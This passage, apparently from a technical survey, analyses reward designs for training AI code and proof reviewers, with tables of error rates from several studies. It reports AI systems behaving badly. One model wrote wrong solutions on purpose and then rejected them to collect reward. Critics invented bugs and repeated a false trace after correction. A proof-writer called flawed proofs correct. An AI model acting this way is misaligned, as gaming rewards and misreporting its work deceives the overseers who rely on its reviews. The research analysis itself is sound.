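|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.01 | 63% | 96% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0 | 25% | 75% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 4% | 37% | 0.68 |

When 80% of the training examples are defective, the reviewer gets the highest reward by rejecting 63% of the correct work. That reward is only 0.08 higher than it would get by rejecting everything, so the reviewer has little incentive to get better at reading the work.

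Balancing the examples or weighting the rewards stops constant rejection from earning a positive average reward. If 80% of the examples are defective, multiplying every reward on correct work by four brings that average back to zero. Neither remedy guarantees the right threshold for deployment. A *c* of zero suits a team that considers both errors equally bad and sees as much defective work as correct work, but few teams meet both conditions.

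### Rewards based on the revised answer

Training can score how much a review helps the author instead of scoring its verdict. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this on mathematics problems in *Critique-RL*. As in the pipelines above, an executor revises its answer after reading the reviewer's critique, which includes a verdict. Training changes only the reviewer.

They began with three rewards that depend only on whether the executor's answer was right before and after the revision. The names in the table are descriptive.

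| Outcome of the revision | Final-answer reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer becomes right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer stays right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right answer becomes wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards produced disappointing reviewers when used to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on school-level problems. The final-answer and change rewards made the reviewer too conservative, so its reviews damaged fewer right answers but repaired few additional wrong ones. The correction reward made it too aggressive, with more repairs but no real drop in damage. Each reviewer got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind, much as if only its threshold for calling an answer wrong had moved.

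The final-answer and change rewards had the same effect, which makes sense because they differ only by whether the original answer was right. The review can't affect that, so both rewards always rank two reviews of the same answer in the same order.

The change reward also looks like the right thing to optimise. Averaged over many problems, it equals *bHr* − (1 − *b*)*Fs*, the earlier formula for the net effect of acting on a reviewer's objections. Xi and colleagues suggest that such rewards neglect discrimination because they depend on the executor's answers. The formula points to a more specific problem. Let *P* be the chance that the answer is wrong, and suppose the executor keeps its answer after an approval. Under the final-answer or change reward, objecting then pays only if

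$$\frac{P}{1-P} > \frac{s}{r}$$

where, as before, *r* is the repair rate after right objections and *s* the damage rate after false ones. If *r* is 20% and *s* is 60%, the reviewer should stay quiet unless it is at least 75% sure of an error. Under the correction reward the right-hand side shrinks to a fifth, and the cut-off drops to 38%. So an executor that botches its repairs teaches the reviewer to keep quiet about errors it can see.

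*ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to criticise scientific reasoning, also scores these four outcomes but gives damage and repair equal weight. A repair scores +1, damage −1, keeping a right answer +0.6 and staying wrong −0.1. For the same executor, those weights would put the cut-off at 81%. The paper argues that a reward must separate harmful changes from mere lack of knowledge. Its own reward does so, but the cut-off still depends on how the executor responds.

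### Rewarding the verdict before the advice

The remedy in *Critique-RL* is to train in two stages. In the first, the reviewer earns 1 if its verdict matches the truth and 0 otherwise, and the executor's revision doesn't count. A small penalty discourages the reviewer from drifting far from its starting point. The second stage adds the revision back in, with the objective

$$k' + \beta_1 v - \beta_2 D$$

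Here *k'* is 1 if the revised answer is right, *v* is 1 if the verdict was right, and *D* measures how much the reviewer differs from the first-stage model. The last two terms preserve the reviewer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones while it learns to give more useful advice. The paper gives *β*₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, so it isn't clear how much the verdict counted.

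The next table shows results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three sets of problems. Each cell gives the executor's final accuracy, then the share of the reviewer's verdicts that were right, both in percent. CTRL is an earlier method that trains on the outcome of the revision.

| | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| Reviewer that imitated example critiques | 51.8 / 67.6 | 78.8 / 79.4 | 59.5 / 68.7 |
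| Reviewer trained with CTRL | 53.9 / 71.4 | 81.4 / 83.4 | 65.0 / 71.7 |
| Reviewer trained with both stages | 58.4 / 85.2 | 87.7 / 90.4 | 65.8 / 78.1 |

The gains in verdict accuracy are large on MATH but smaller than they look on GSM8K. The executor was right on 76% of the GSM8K problems, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 76%, almost as high as the reviewer that imitated example critiques. Xi and colleagues report that the first stage improved judgement of both right and wrong answers during training. Their test results give only overall accuracy, so we don't know how often the reviewer approved wrong answers or rejected right ones.

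They also removed parts of the method in turn, using the 3B model.

| | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6 / 82.8 | 56.7 / 69.9 |
| First stage only | 45.9 / 78.7 | 54.7 / 68.2 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 / 79.7 | 53.9 / 66.5 |
| Second stage without the *v* and *D* terms | 47.3 / 77.7 | 53.5 / 61.6 |
| Second stage with the change reward | 48.2 / 82.6 | 53.9 / 68.4 |
| Second stage with the correction reward | 47.7 / 82.0 | 54.7 / 68.4 |

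Dropping the *v* and *D* terms from the second stage hurt the verdicts most, more than skipping the first stage. The order of the stages therefore seems to matter less than continuing to reward correct verdicts. The correction reward did little harm when combined with those terms, although it had made the reviewer aggressive when used alone.

However, differences of two or three points on AQuA shouldn't count for much. As explained above, replacing the final-answer reward with the change reward shouldn't alter what the reviewer learns, yet it lowered final accuracy on AQuA by 2.8 points, about as much as removing a whole stage did.

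The method transferred less well to TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions outside the training data. With a stronger executor that answered 21.6% of the questions correctly, reviewers trained by other methods judged only 21% to 24% of the answers correctly, about the same as approving everything. The two-stage reviewer reached 51%, but rejecting everything would have scored 78%. These totals imply that it approved between 35% and 62% of the wrong answers, depending on how many of its mistakes were rejections of correct ones.

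Better verdicts also helped the executor very little on that test. Its final accuracy was 30.4% with the two-stage reviewer and 29.8% with the one that imitated critiques. Most of the improvement over 21.6% may have come from having a second try.

### Verdicts on the work of coding agents

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a reviewer of coding agents with the plain +1 and −1 reward. The reviewer reads a task and the complete record of an agent's attempt, which can include hundreds of steps, then writes an analysis and says whether the agent resolved the issue. It earns +1 for approving a run that passes the tests or rejecting one that fails them, and −1 for anything else, including an unreadable verdict.

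The collection they used has 155,000 successful runs and 103,000 failed ones. For reinforcement learning, they took all the failed runs that remained after setting aside other data, and an equal number of successful ones. They kept all the runs on a fifth of the issues for testing.

Before that, the model imitated about 10,000 worked analyses, half of successful runs and half of failed ones. GPT-5.5 wrote them after comparing a successful run with a failed one on the same issue. Hu and Chong say it is an open question whether reinforcement learning alone would have been enough. The starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rejected only 51 of the 14,704 failed test runs. At that rate, eight attempts at judging a failed run would include a rejection at most about 3% of the time, so the model would almost never have had a correct rejection to learn from.

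The error rates below follow from the published counts. The first row covers only the runs in which the starting model gave a usable verdict (about 86%).

| | False rejection rate | False approval rate | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.55 | 2.92 |
| After imitating analyses | 32.7% | 37.6% | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| After reinforcement learning | 14.8% | 35.9% | 1.41 | 0.34 |

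Imitation mostly raised the model's threshold for approval. The model went from approving every run to rejecting a third of the successful ones, and its overall accuracy of 66% was no better than if it had approved every run. Reinforcement learning then more than halved the false rejections without leading the model to approve more failed runs. This made the model better at telling successful runs from failed ones, which few of the prompt changes described earlier achieved. The improvement came from a reward that treats false approvals and false rejections alike.

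The gain varied by source. On runs from SWE-Smith, the largest of the three sources of test tasks, the final model wrongly rejected 8% of successes. On R2E-Gym, the smallest, it still wrongly rejected 33%, and its detection rate fell from 64% to 52% during reinforcement learning. Hu and Chong think the smaller amount of R2E-Gym data may explain the weaker results. They haven't yet isolated the effect of balancing the data by comparing it with other ratios. All the runs came from one agent model, and a reviewer might do worse on another model's mistakes.

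### When the label is wrong

Tests supply the labels for this kind of training, so a faulty test can reward the wrong verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had models audit all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming exercises. The models flagged 57% of the tasks, most often because the description was ambiguous.

One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both end dates. There are ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. A reviewer in training would get −1 for approving a program that returned ten and +1 for rejecting it, whatever its objection. Enough labels like this would teach a model to find fault with correct code. The audit relied mainly on models' judgement, but it rediscovered nine of ten bugs that users had already reported.

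### A critic that loses by objecting wrongly

The audit grew out of experiments on debate, in which a strong model argues about an answer and a weaker model judges it. Elasky and Nakasako had found that debate did worse in 11 of 16 conditions than consultancy, where the model that wrote the answer argues for it unopposed. The later paper attributes some of those results to faulty tests.

In the later experiments, a proposer writes a solution and a critic chooses whether to agree with it. Under the prompt for code tasks, the critic loses if it disputes a solution the judge finds correct, and both sides win if it rightly agrees. The critic may argue only about whether the program gives correct output, so complaints about speed or memory don't count. These rules appear only in the prompt, and no model received an actual reward. The experiments therefore test how models behave when told of such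 a reward, not how training on it would change them.

Elasky and colleagues found that, compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. In those three, wrong approvals as a share of all verdicts fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and wrong rejections didn't increase. Rates calculated from the published shares show that the critics rarely disputed correct solutions.

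| Critic | Task | False rejection rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 3% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16% | 37% |

The paper doesn't include a critic without the rule against wrongful objections, so its results don't establish that the rule caused the low figures in the first column. It also doesn't include an adversarial critic, one that has to oppose every solution or that wins whenever the proposer loses. Earlier debate research used such critics, but with other tasks and models, so comparisons across papers are unreliable.

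The rule didn't stop critics from inventing bugs. On one programming task, Qwen3.5-122B, as the critic, traced a correct program by hand, left out the line that reduces a counter, and reported an output of −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues think such inventions are more common in code than in logic puzzles because a false trace looks plausible to a judge that doesn't run the program.

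The judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post on the experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suspect that much of the judging is rubber-stamping. That would matter more in training, where the critic's reward depends on the judge's verdict rather than the truth, so the critic could earn rewards with convincing false objections.

Elasky and colleagues' post also describes a reward they plan to use for training. When the critic and proposer disagree, the one judged right would gain and the other would lose. They would get nothing for agreeing correctly, and both would lose for agreeing on a wrong solution. If every gain and loss is the same size and the judge is always right, the critic should object whenever it thinks the chance of an error is above 33%. Under the rules in the prompt, which also reward correct agreement, the cut-off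 is 50%, so removing that reward encourages the critic to object more readily. The researchers plan to compare the planned reward with a purely adversarial one, and had published no training results for either as of their June 2026 update.

### Training against sycophancy

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, would lead a reviewer to give false approvals. Training to remove it might cause false rejections instead. A single search of recent preprints found no study that measured whether this training makes reviewers raise more unfounded objections, though one may exist.

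The nearest evidence comes from question answering. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a user's hesitant suggestion of the right answer. It concludes that training a model only to be sceptical of users can make it reject true information. Models trained with the paper's own method, which targets their reasoning instead, accepted 65% to 80% of the right suggestions, depending on the model.

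*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving in to unsupported pressure from changing an answer in response to real evidence. Several representative methods that made models give in less also made them respond less to evidence, even when the training targeted both behaviours. The two behaviours seem to rely on overlapping parts of the model, though the overlap varies between models and tasks. If judging work uses the same parts, a reviewer trained to resist an author's confidence might also discount the author's good arguments, but the paper did not test reviews.

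If the user is wrong in every training example, a model can succeed by always disagreeing. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) guards against this by pairing each trivia question with both a right and a wrong user opinion, and training the model to agree with the right one and correct the wrong one. A training set for reviewers could likewise include both sound and flawed work from confident authors.

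### Right verdicts for invented reasons

A verdict reward doesn't depend on why the reviewer reached its verdict. Suppose four of eight reviews reject the change to `total == 50` because customers would now pay for delivery on orders above £50, and the other four reject it because of an imagined crash. All eight earn +1. If other reviews of the same change wrongly approve it, training makes the reviewer more likely to give either reason in future, including the imagined crash.

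It's hard to tell how often this happens. Hu and Chong haven't yet checked whether their model's analyses are coherent or rest on evidence. Xi and colleagues report that GPT-4o rated 93% of 600 critiques from their trained reviewer as high quality, but they sampled only critiques that had already led to a successful repair. In the debate experiments, Claude Opus reviewed transcripts from the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. It labeled 30% to 75% of the judge's correct rejections "lucky", depending on the format, because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. That judge wasn't trained on verdicts, and no person checked Claude's labels, but the figures show how many correct verdicts can lack a sound basis.

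The reward has the same weakness when the correct verdict is approval. A reviewer that approves the delivery change but adds five nitpicks and a false warning gets the same reward as one that approves it without comment. Unless a separate reward covers the findings, a reviewer could score perfectly on verdicts and still produce as much performative criticism as it did before training.

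## Training that rewards sound and useful objections

Some training methods score the content of a review, either alongside its verdict or instead of it. People or another model can judge whether the objections are sound, or a program can check whether the work improves once someone acts on them.

### Human comparisons of critiques

OpenAI used human judgement to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that criticises code written by ChatGPT. Contractors first edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, they checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement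 learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in code because people who compare critiques of ordinary code may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed. A contractor who planted the bug knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on naturally occurring bugs, partly because CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented fewer problems. The paper's abstract gives the same 63% for a comparison with critiques written by people, so it's unclear which comparison produced the figure. An overall preference also reflects accuracy, completeness and style together, so it doesn't show how many fewer problems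 CriticGPT invented.

These results don't show how often CriticGPT would object to correct code. Most of its training examples contained a planted bug, so it had little practice at concluding that code was correct. McAleese and colleagues collected some comparisons on unaltered code, but contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and training on that data produced worse critics. Unaltered code may also contain errors, since CriticGPT found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT answers that human raters had marked as flawless.

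After training, a search procedure controlled how thorough the critiques were. It generated 28 candidates for each piece of code, forcing the model to quote passages and comment on them, and picked the candidate with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \text{length modifier} \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Suppose a critique with one comment scores 1.0 and a critique with three comments scores 0.5 because two of the three are doubtful. If the modifier adds 0.1 per comment, the short critique wins by 1.1 to 0.8. If it adds 0.4, the long one wins by 1.7 to 1.4. The modifier therefore sets the threshold for adding another comment. A positive modifier adds the same bonus for each comment whether or not the code has a bug.

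People working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone, and they often deleted its comments. But OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. This is a risk for any reward based on human preference, because a false finding that persuades the rater gets the same reward as a true one.

Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, later wrote with colleagues that the model was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". It had been trained on fairly short answers.

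### Checking whether the stated faults exist

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a second model to check the objections. Their reviewer reads a mathematical proof, summarises any faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematical experts scored the training proofs on the same scale. If the expert's score is *s* and the reviewer's is *s'*, the reviewer at first earned

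$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as its answer followed the required format. Like the verdict rewards above, this pays in full for a right score based on an invented fault.

To prevent this, experts rated a set of the reviewer's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to give the same ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it states are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if they all hold up, or if it states none, provided that the wording is accurate and the score fits the stated faults. The reviewer's reward then became

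$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score now gets no reward if all the reasons given for it are invented. A correct approval that includes an invented fault also gets no reward, though it would get the full reward if only the verdict counted.

The extra term also changes how likely a fault must be before the reviewer should report it. Suppose the reviewer finds one possible fault, which is real with probability *P*, and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes. If the fault would be fatal, reporting it earns *P* on average and approving the proof earns 1 − *P*, so the cut-off is 50%, the same as without the meta-verifier. If the fault would be minor, reporting it still earns *P*, but approving earns 1 − *P*/2, because giving a 1 to a proof that deserves 0.5 earns half the reward. The cut-off is therefore 67%, up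 from 50% under the score reward alone. In theory, the new reward discourages doubtful objections about minor faults without discouraging reports of fatal ones.

The training also leaves some room for a verifier to play safe by reporting no faults. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that finds no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score term penalises a missed fault, and it removes just half the reward when the fault is minor.

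On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the scores stayed as accurate as before, so a test of verdicts alone would not have detected the improvement. However, the quality ratings came from the same meta-verifier whose high ratings the reviewer had been rewarded for earning in training. Some of the gain could come from objections that the meta-verifier rates highly but an expert would not find convincing.

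A convincing false objection could also affect later training. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced human annotation with an automatic process. The reviewer analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score as its label. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got a 1. If it confirmed a false objection often enough, a sound proof would therefore be labelled as flawed, and the next reviewer would be trained to reject similar proofs. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

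The paper doesn't report a false rejection rate, but its competition results give a hint. To solve the hardest problems, the final model kept revising a pool of proofs, stopping early if one passed all 64 of its own reviews. Experts then judged the best proofs, and the problems the model had fully solved, including five of the six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, had proofs that passed all 64. If each review independently had a 5% chance of wrongly faulting a correct proof, only about 4% of correct proofs would pass them all, so false alarms on these proofs must have been rare. But the model had chosen them from a large pool, and nobody knows how many correct proofs it discarded.

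Later work has adopted the meta-verifier. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a proof reviewer in a similar way and accepts a proof only if eight separate reviews all accept it, because some reviews may miss a subtle error. With the same 5% false-alarm rate per review, this rule would reject up to 34% of correct proofs. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the idea to images, and gets better results when the reviewer marks a fault with a box on the picture than when it describes the fault in words. Like the file and line number in a code review, a box commits the reviewer to a definite place that someone can check.

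### Rewarding a better revision

A sound objection can still be useless to the author. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a reviewer to imitate example critiques of competition mathematics. With Qwen2.5-14B as both reviewer and solver, the share of correct verdicts rose from 52% to 81%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many critiques reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, or located an error without giving a definite fix. The solver got only 14% of the problems right, so if the test used its answers in their natural proportions, a reviewer that rejected every answer would have scored 86%, higher than the trained reviewer's 81%.

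Their remedy adds a second reward to the usual one for a right verdict. The total is

$$R_j + \lambda R_r$$

where *R*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for a right verdict and 0 otherwise. If the reviewer rightly rejects a wrong answer, the executor revises it eight times, and *R*<sub>r</sub> is the share of revisions that end up right. In every other case *R*<sub>r</sub> is 0. The weight *λ* was 0 for the first 600 training steps, since revisions are expensive to generate, and 1 for the next 300.

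A reviewer that approves a correct answer therefore earns 1, and one that rejects it earns nothing, whatever the executor does next. With *r* as the repair rate, as before, objecting is worthwhile if

$$P > \frac{1}{2 + \lambda r}$$

For a repair rate of 20% and *λ* = 1, the cut-off is 45%, and it approaches 50% as the repair rate falls. An executor that is bad at repairs therefore has little effect on the reviewer's cut-off. Under the final-answer reward that Xi and colleagues tried in *Critique-RL*, a reviewer paired with such an executor could learn not to raise objections.

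The table shows the executor's final accuracy in percent, with Qwen2.5-14B in both roles.

| Reviewer | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Imitated example critiques | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then trained on verdicts | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Then trained further on verdicts | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Or trained further on verdicts and revisions | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

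The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where the revision reward adds 1.3 to 2.1 points. Most of the improvement over imitation came from rewarding correct verdicts. With a stronger model in both roles, adding the revision stage raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and lowered it very slightly on the other two sets.

Final accuracy reflects both the wrong answers that revisions fixed and the correct answers they spoiled, and Tang and colleagues don't say how many they spoiled. Their ProcessBench results do limit how many correct solutions the reviewers could have rejected. They report the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on faulty ones, which can't be high if either number is very low. The stronger reviewer scored 86.3 on school-level problems, so it rejected at most 24% of the correct solutions. Its score of 72.3 on olympiad problems allows up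 to 43%, so the limit isn't very informative there.

A revision reward can also encourage the wrong kind of help, because a reviewer can earn it by solving the problem and putting the answer in its critique. Tang and colleagues filtered the imitation data to remove examples that risked leaking the solution, but the reward itself does not penalize leaks.

### Noise in the reward for a critique

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why verdicts are a noisy measure of a critique's quality. A reviewer has only two possible verdicts, so a random guess is right half the time, whereas a mathematical solution with a mistake in it rarely reaches the right number. Many critiques with faulty reasoning therefore earn the full reward for a right verdict, which was 0.7 in the paper's experiments.

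They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, including its own. To reduce the noise, they had it revise each solution *n* times after reading the critique, counted the *k* revisions that came out right, and added

$$R_q = \begin{cases} 0.1 \cdot k/n & \text{if the critique approves the solution} \\ 0.7 \cdot k/n & \text{if the critique rejects it} \end{cases}$$

Averaging over more revisions gives a less noisy estimate but takes more computation, so they used only one. Even so, they report that Qwen2.5-7B got better at both solving problems and judging solutions. The judgement test contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, but the published accuracies don't separate false rejections from false approvals.

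The formula barely penalises rejecting correct work, because its second line applies to every rejection, including a wrong one. If a critique rejects a correct solution and the model keeps its answer, *k*/*n* is 1 and the critique earns 0.7, only 0.1 less than it would have earned by approving. Suppose the model responds to criticism as Gemini did in Tanveer's self-review experiment, repairing 9 of 41 rightly rejected answers and spoiling 3 of 18 correct ones. If approved answers stay as they are, objecting then earns more on average whenever the chance of an error is above 20%, compared with 50% if only the verdict were rewarded. Restricting the second line to rejections of wrong solutions, as Tang and colleagues do, would avoid the problem.

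Yang and colleagues also describe a shortcut the model took when they trained it only on critiques of its own fresh solutions. Wrong solutions are easy to write, and the model appeared to write them deliberately, then reject them all to collect the reward. Using a fixed set of solutions prevented this, as did rewarding correct solutions alongside correct critiques.

### The same reviews under three rewards

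The table compares these rewards on seven reviews from the delivery example, assuming that the meta-verifier is always right, a rejection means a score of 0, and the executor doesn't change approved code. For simplicity, each reward based on revision uses only one revision.

| Review | Shao and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct change, `total >= 50`** | | | |
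| Approves with no findings | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Approves but warns of an imagined crash | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rejects over an imagined crash; the executor changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Rejects because 50 has no name; the executor names it | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Defective change, `total == 50`** | | | |
| Approves with no findings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects over the real fault; the executor fixes it | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
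| Rejects over an imagined crash; the executor fixes the real fault anyway | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |

All three rewards discourage silence about a serious defect, but only the meta-verifier distinguishes a real fault from an imagined one in the last two rows. If the meta-verifier accepts the imagined crash as real, that review also earns 1. The rewards based on revision depend on the final code, so a false claim can't earn them just by being persuasive. They can still reward a false claim by accident, when the executor rereads its code and finds the real fault. Averaging over several revisions reduces the effect of such accidents, because a critique that names the real fault should lead to more repairs.

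The trivial edit to the constant earns almost as much as a clean verdict under Yang and colleagues' reward, because the code still works afterwards. Shao and colleagues' scale has a middle value, so a reviewer could also earn half their reward by giving the correct change 0.5 for its unnamed constant, if the meta-verifier accepted the complaint.

CriticGPT's reward has no fixed value for any of these reviews. The contractors had instructions to prefer accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks, which should count against the complaint about the unnamed constant. A critique that reported an imagined crash would score well only if the contractors couldn't tell that the crash was false. A critique that missed a bug nobody had planted wouldn't be penalized unless the contractor spotted the bug.

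### Training the model that receives the criticism

*ReCrit* also rewards changes from wrong to right and penalises changes from right to wrong, but it trains the model that answers the criticism, so its training affects the repair rate *r* and the damage rate *s*. The 81% cut-off calculated above from its reward weights would apply to a reviewer trained with the same weights, but the paper doesn't train one.

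In training, the model answers a multiple-choice science question, receives a stock message that challenges the answer, asks for a check or expresses approval, and then answers again. Mixing the three kinds of message prevents it from learning to change its answer whenever it is criticized. In tests on chemistry questions, the trained Qwen3.5-4B corrected a wrong answer on 16.5% of the questions, up from 1.0% for the untrained model. It also changed a right answer to a wrong one on 6.0%, up from 1.5%. That is about 12% of its initially right answers, compared with 3% before. Changes from right to wrong became more common in all six combinations of model and subject, although accuracy after criticism also rose in all six.

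The extra spoiled answers probably come from the separate model that picks the final answer, not from the reward. When the researchers added the components one at a time to the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the reward and its weights lowered the average share of spoiled answers from 2.7% to 1.7% and raised corrections from 2.8% to 8.1%. They added the separate model last. It reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one, and adding it raised corrections to 13.5% but spoiled answers to 4.6%. It is supposed to tidy up the final answer, but it seems to act as a third attempt at the question.

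With a small penalty for staying wrong, the model corrected more answers. With a larger one, it corrected fewer and changed more correct answers to wrong ones, presumably because it began to change answers for the sake of it. The stock messages contain no specific objections, so the experiment can't show whether the trained model would recognise a false claim about a particular step.

### Separate reviewers for training and deployment

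When a company trains a code-writing model, a reviewer can supply the reward. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from a reviewer used this way than from one that people use. The training reviewer can also see extra details about the task and enforce the instructions exactly, whereas a deployed reviewer often has an incomplete request and has to avoid assuming it knows what the developer intended.

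Trębacz and colleagues therefore think that using one verifier for both purposes "risks failure in both". A code-writing model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may become too cautious or write in a stilted style, which then annoys the people who review its code. Trębacz and colleagues don't report an experiment comparing a shared verifier with separate ones.

Over-sensitivity also weakens the training signal for the code-writing model. If the reward is 1 when the checker approves a program and 0 otherwise, the average reward is higher for correct programs than for defective ones by *H* − *F*, the detection rate minus the false rejection rate. For the reviewer in the earlier examples, that difference is 50 points when it rejects 75% of defective and 25% of correct work, but only 33 points at the over-sensitive setting, where it rejects 96% and 63%.

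The better argument for preferring false rejections to false approvals is that a checker that regularly approves some kind of bug teaches the model to write that bug, while random false rejections mostly slow learning. But false rejections can also be systematic. If the checker always rejected bare numbers, the model would learn to name every constant. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, which suggests that some errors do little harm. It doesn't examine which errors lead to which outcomes, so it can't show that false rejections are safer.

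A company that wants two reviewers could train them with different rewards. Yang and colleagues tried a reward of 0.8 for a correct rejection and 0.6 for a correct approval, which favors objecting when the chance that a solution is wrong is above 43%. They then swapped the two values, which raised the cut-off to 57%. The first version's approvals were right more often than the second's, but it approved fewer of the correct solutions.

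OpenAI treats writing code and reviewing it as separate tasks, but the same underlying Codex model does both. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but that no clean, direct measurement of this exists. They rely on the comparison between Codex-written and human-written code described earlier.

DeepSeekMath-V2 goes further and uses one model to write proofs, review them and check the reviews. That may be safer for proofs, because the standard is the same in training and in use, and whether an argument has a gap doesn't depend on who wrote it. The model still needed training to judge its own work. When Shao and colleagues first asked the proof-writing model for a proof and an assessment together, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate reviewer easily found flaws. They then based 76% of its reward on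 the proof and 24% on honest assessment. A model that submits a fatally flawed proof can now earn that 24% by identifying the flaw, but earns nothing if it calls the proof correct.
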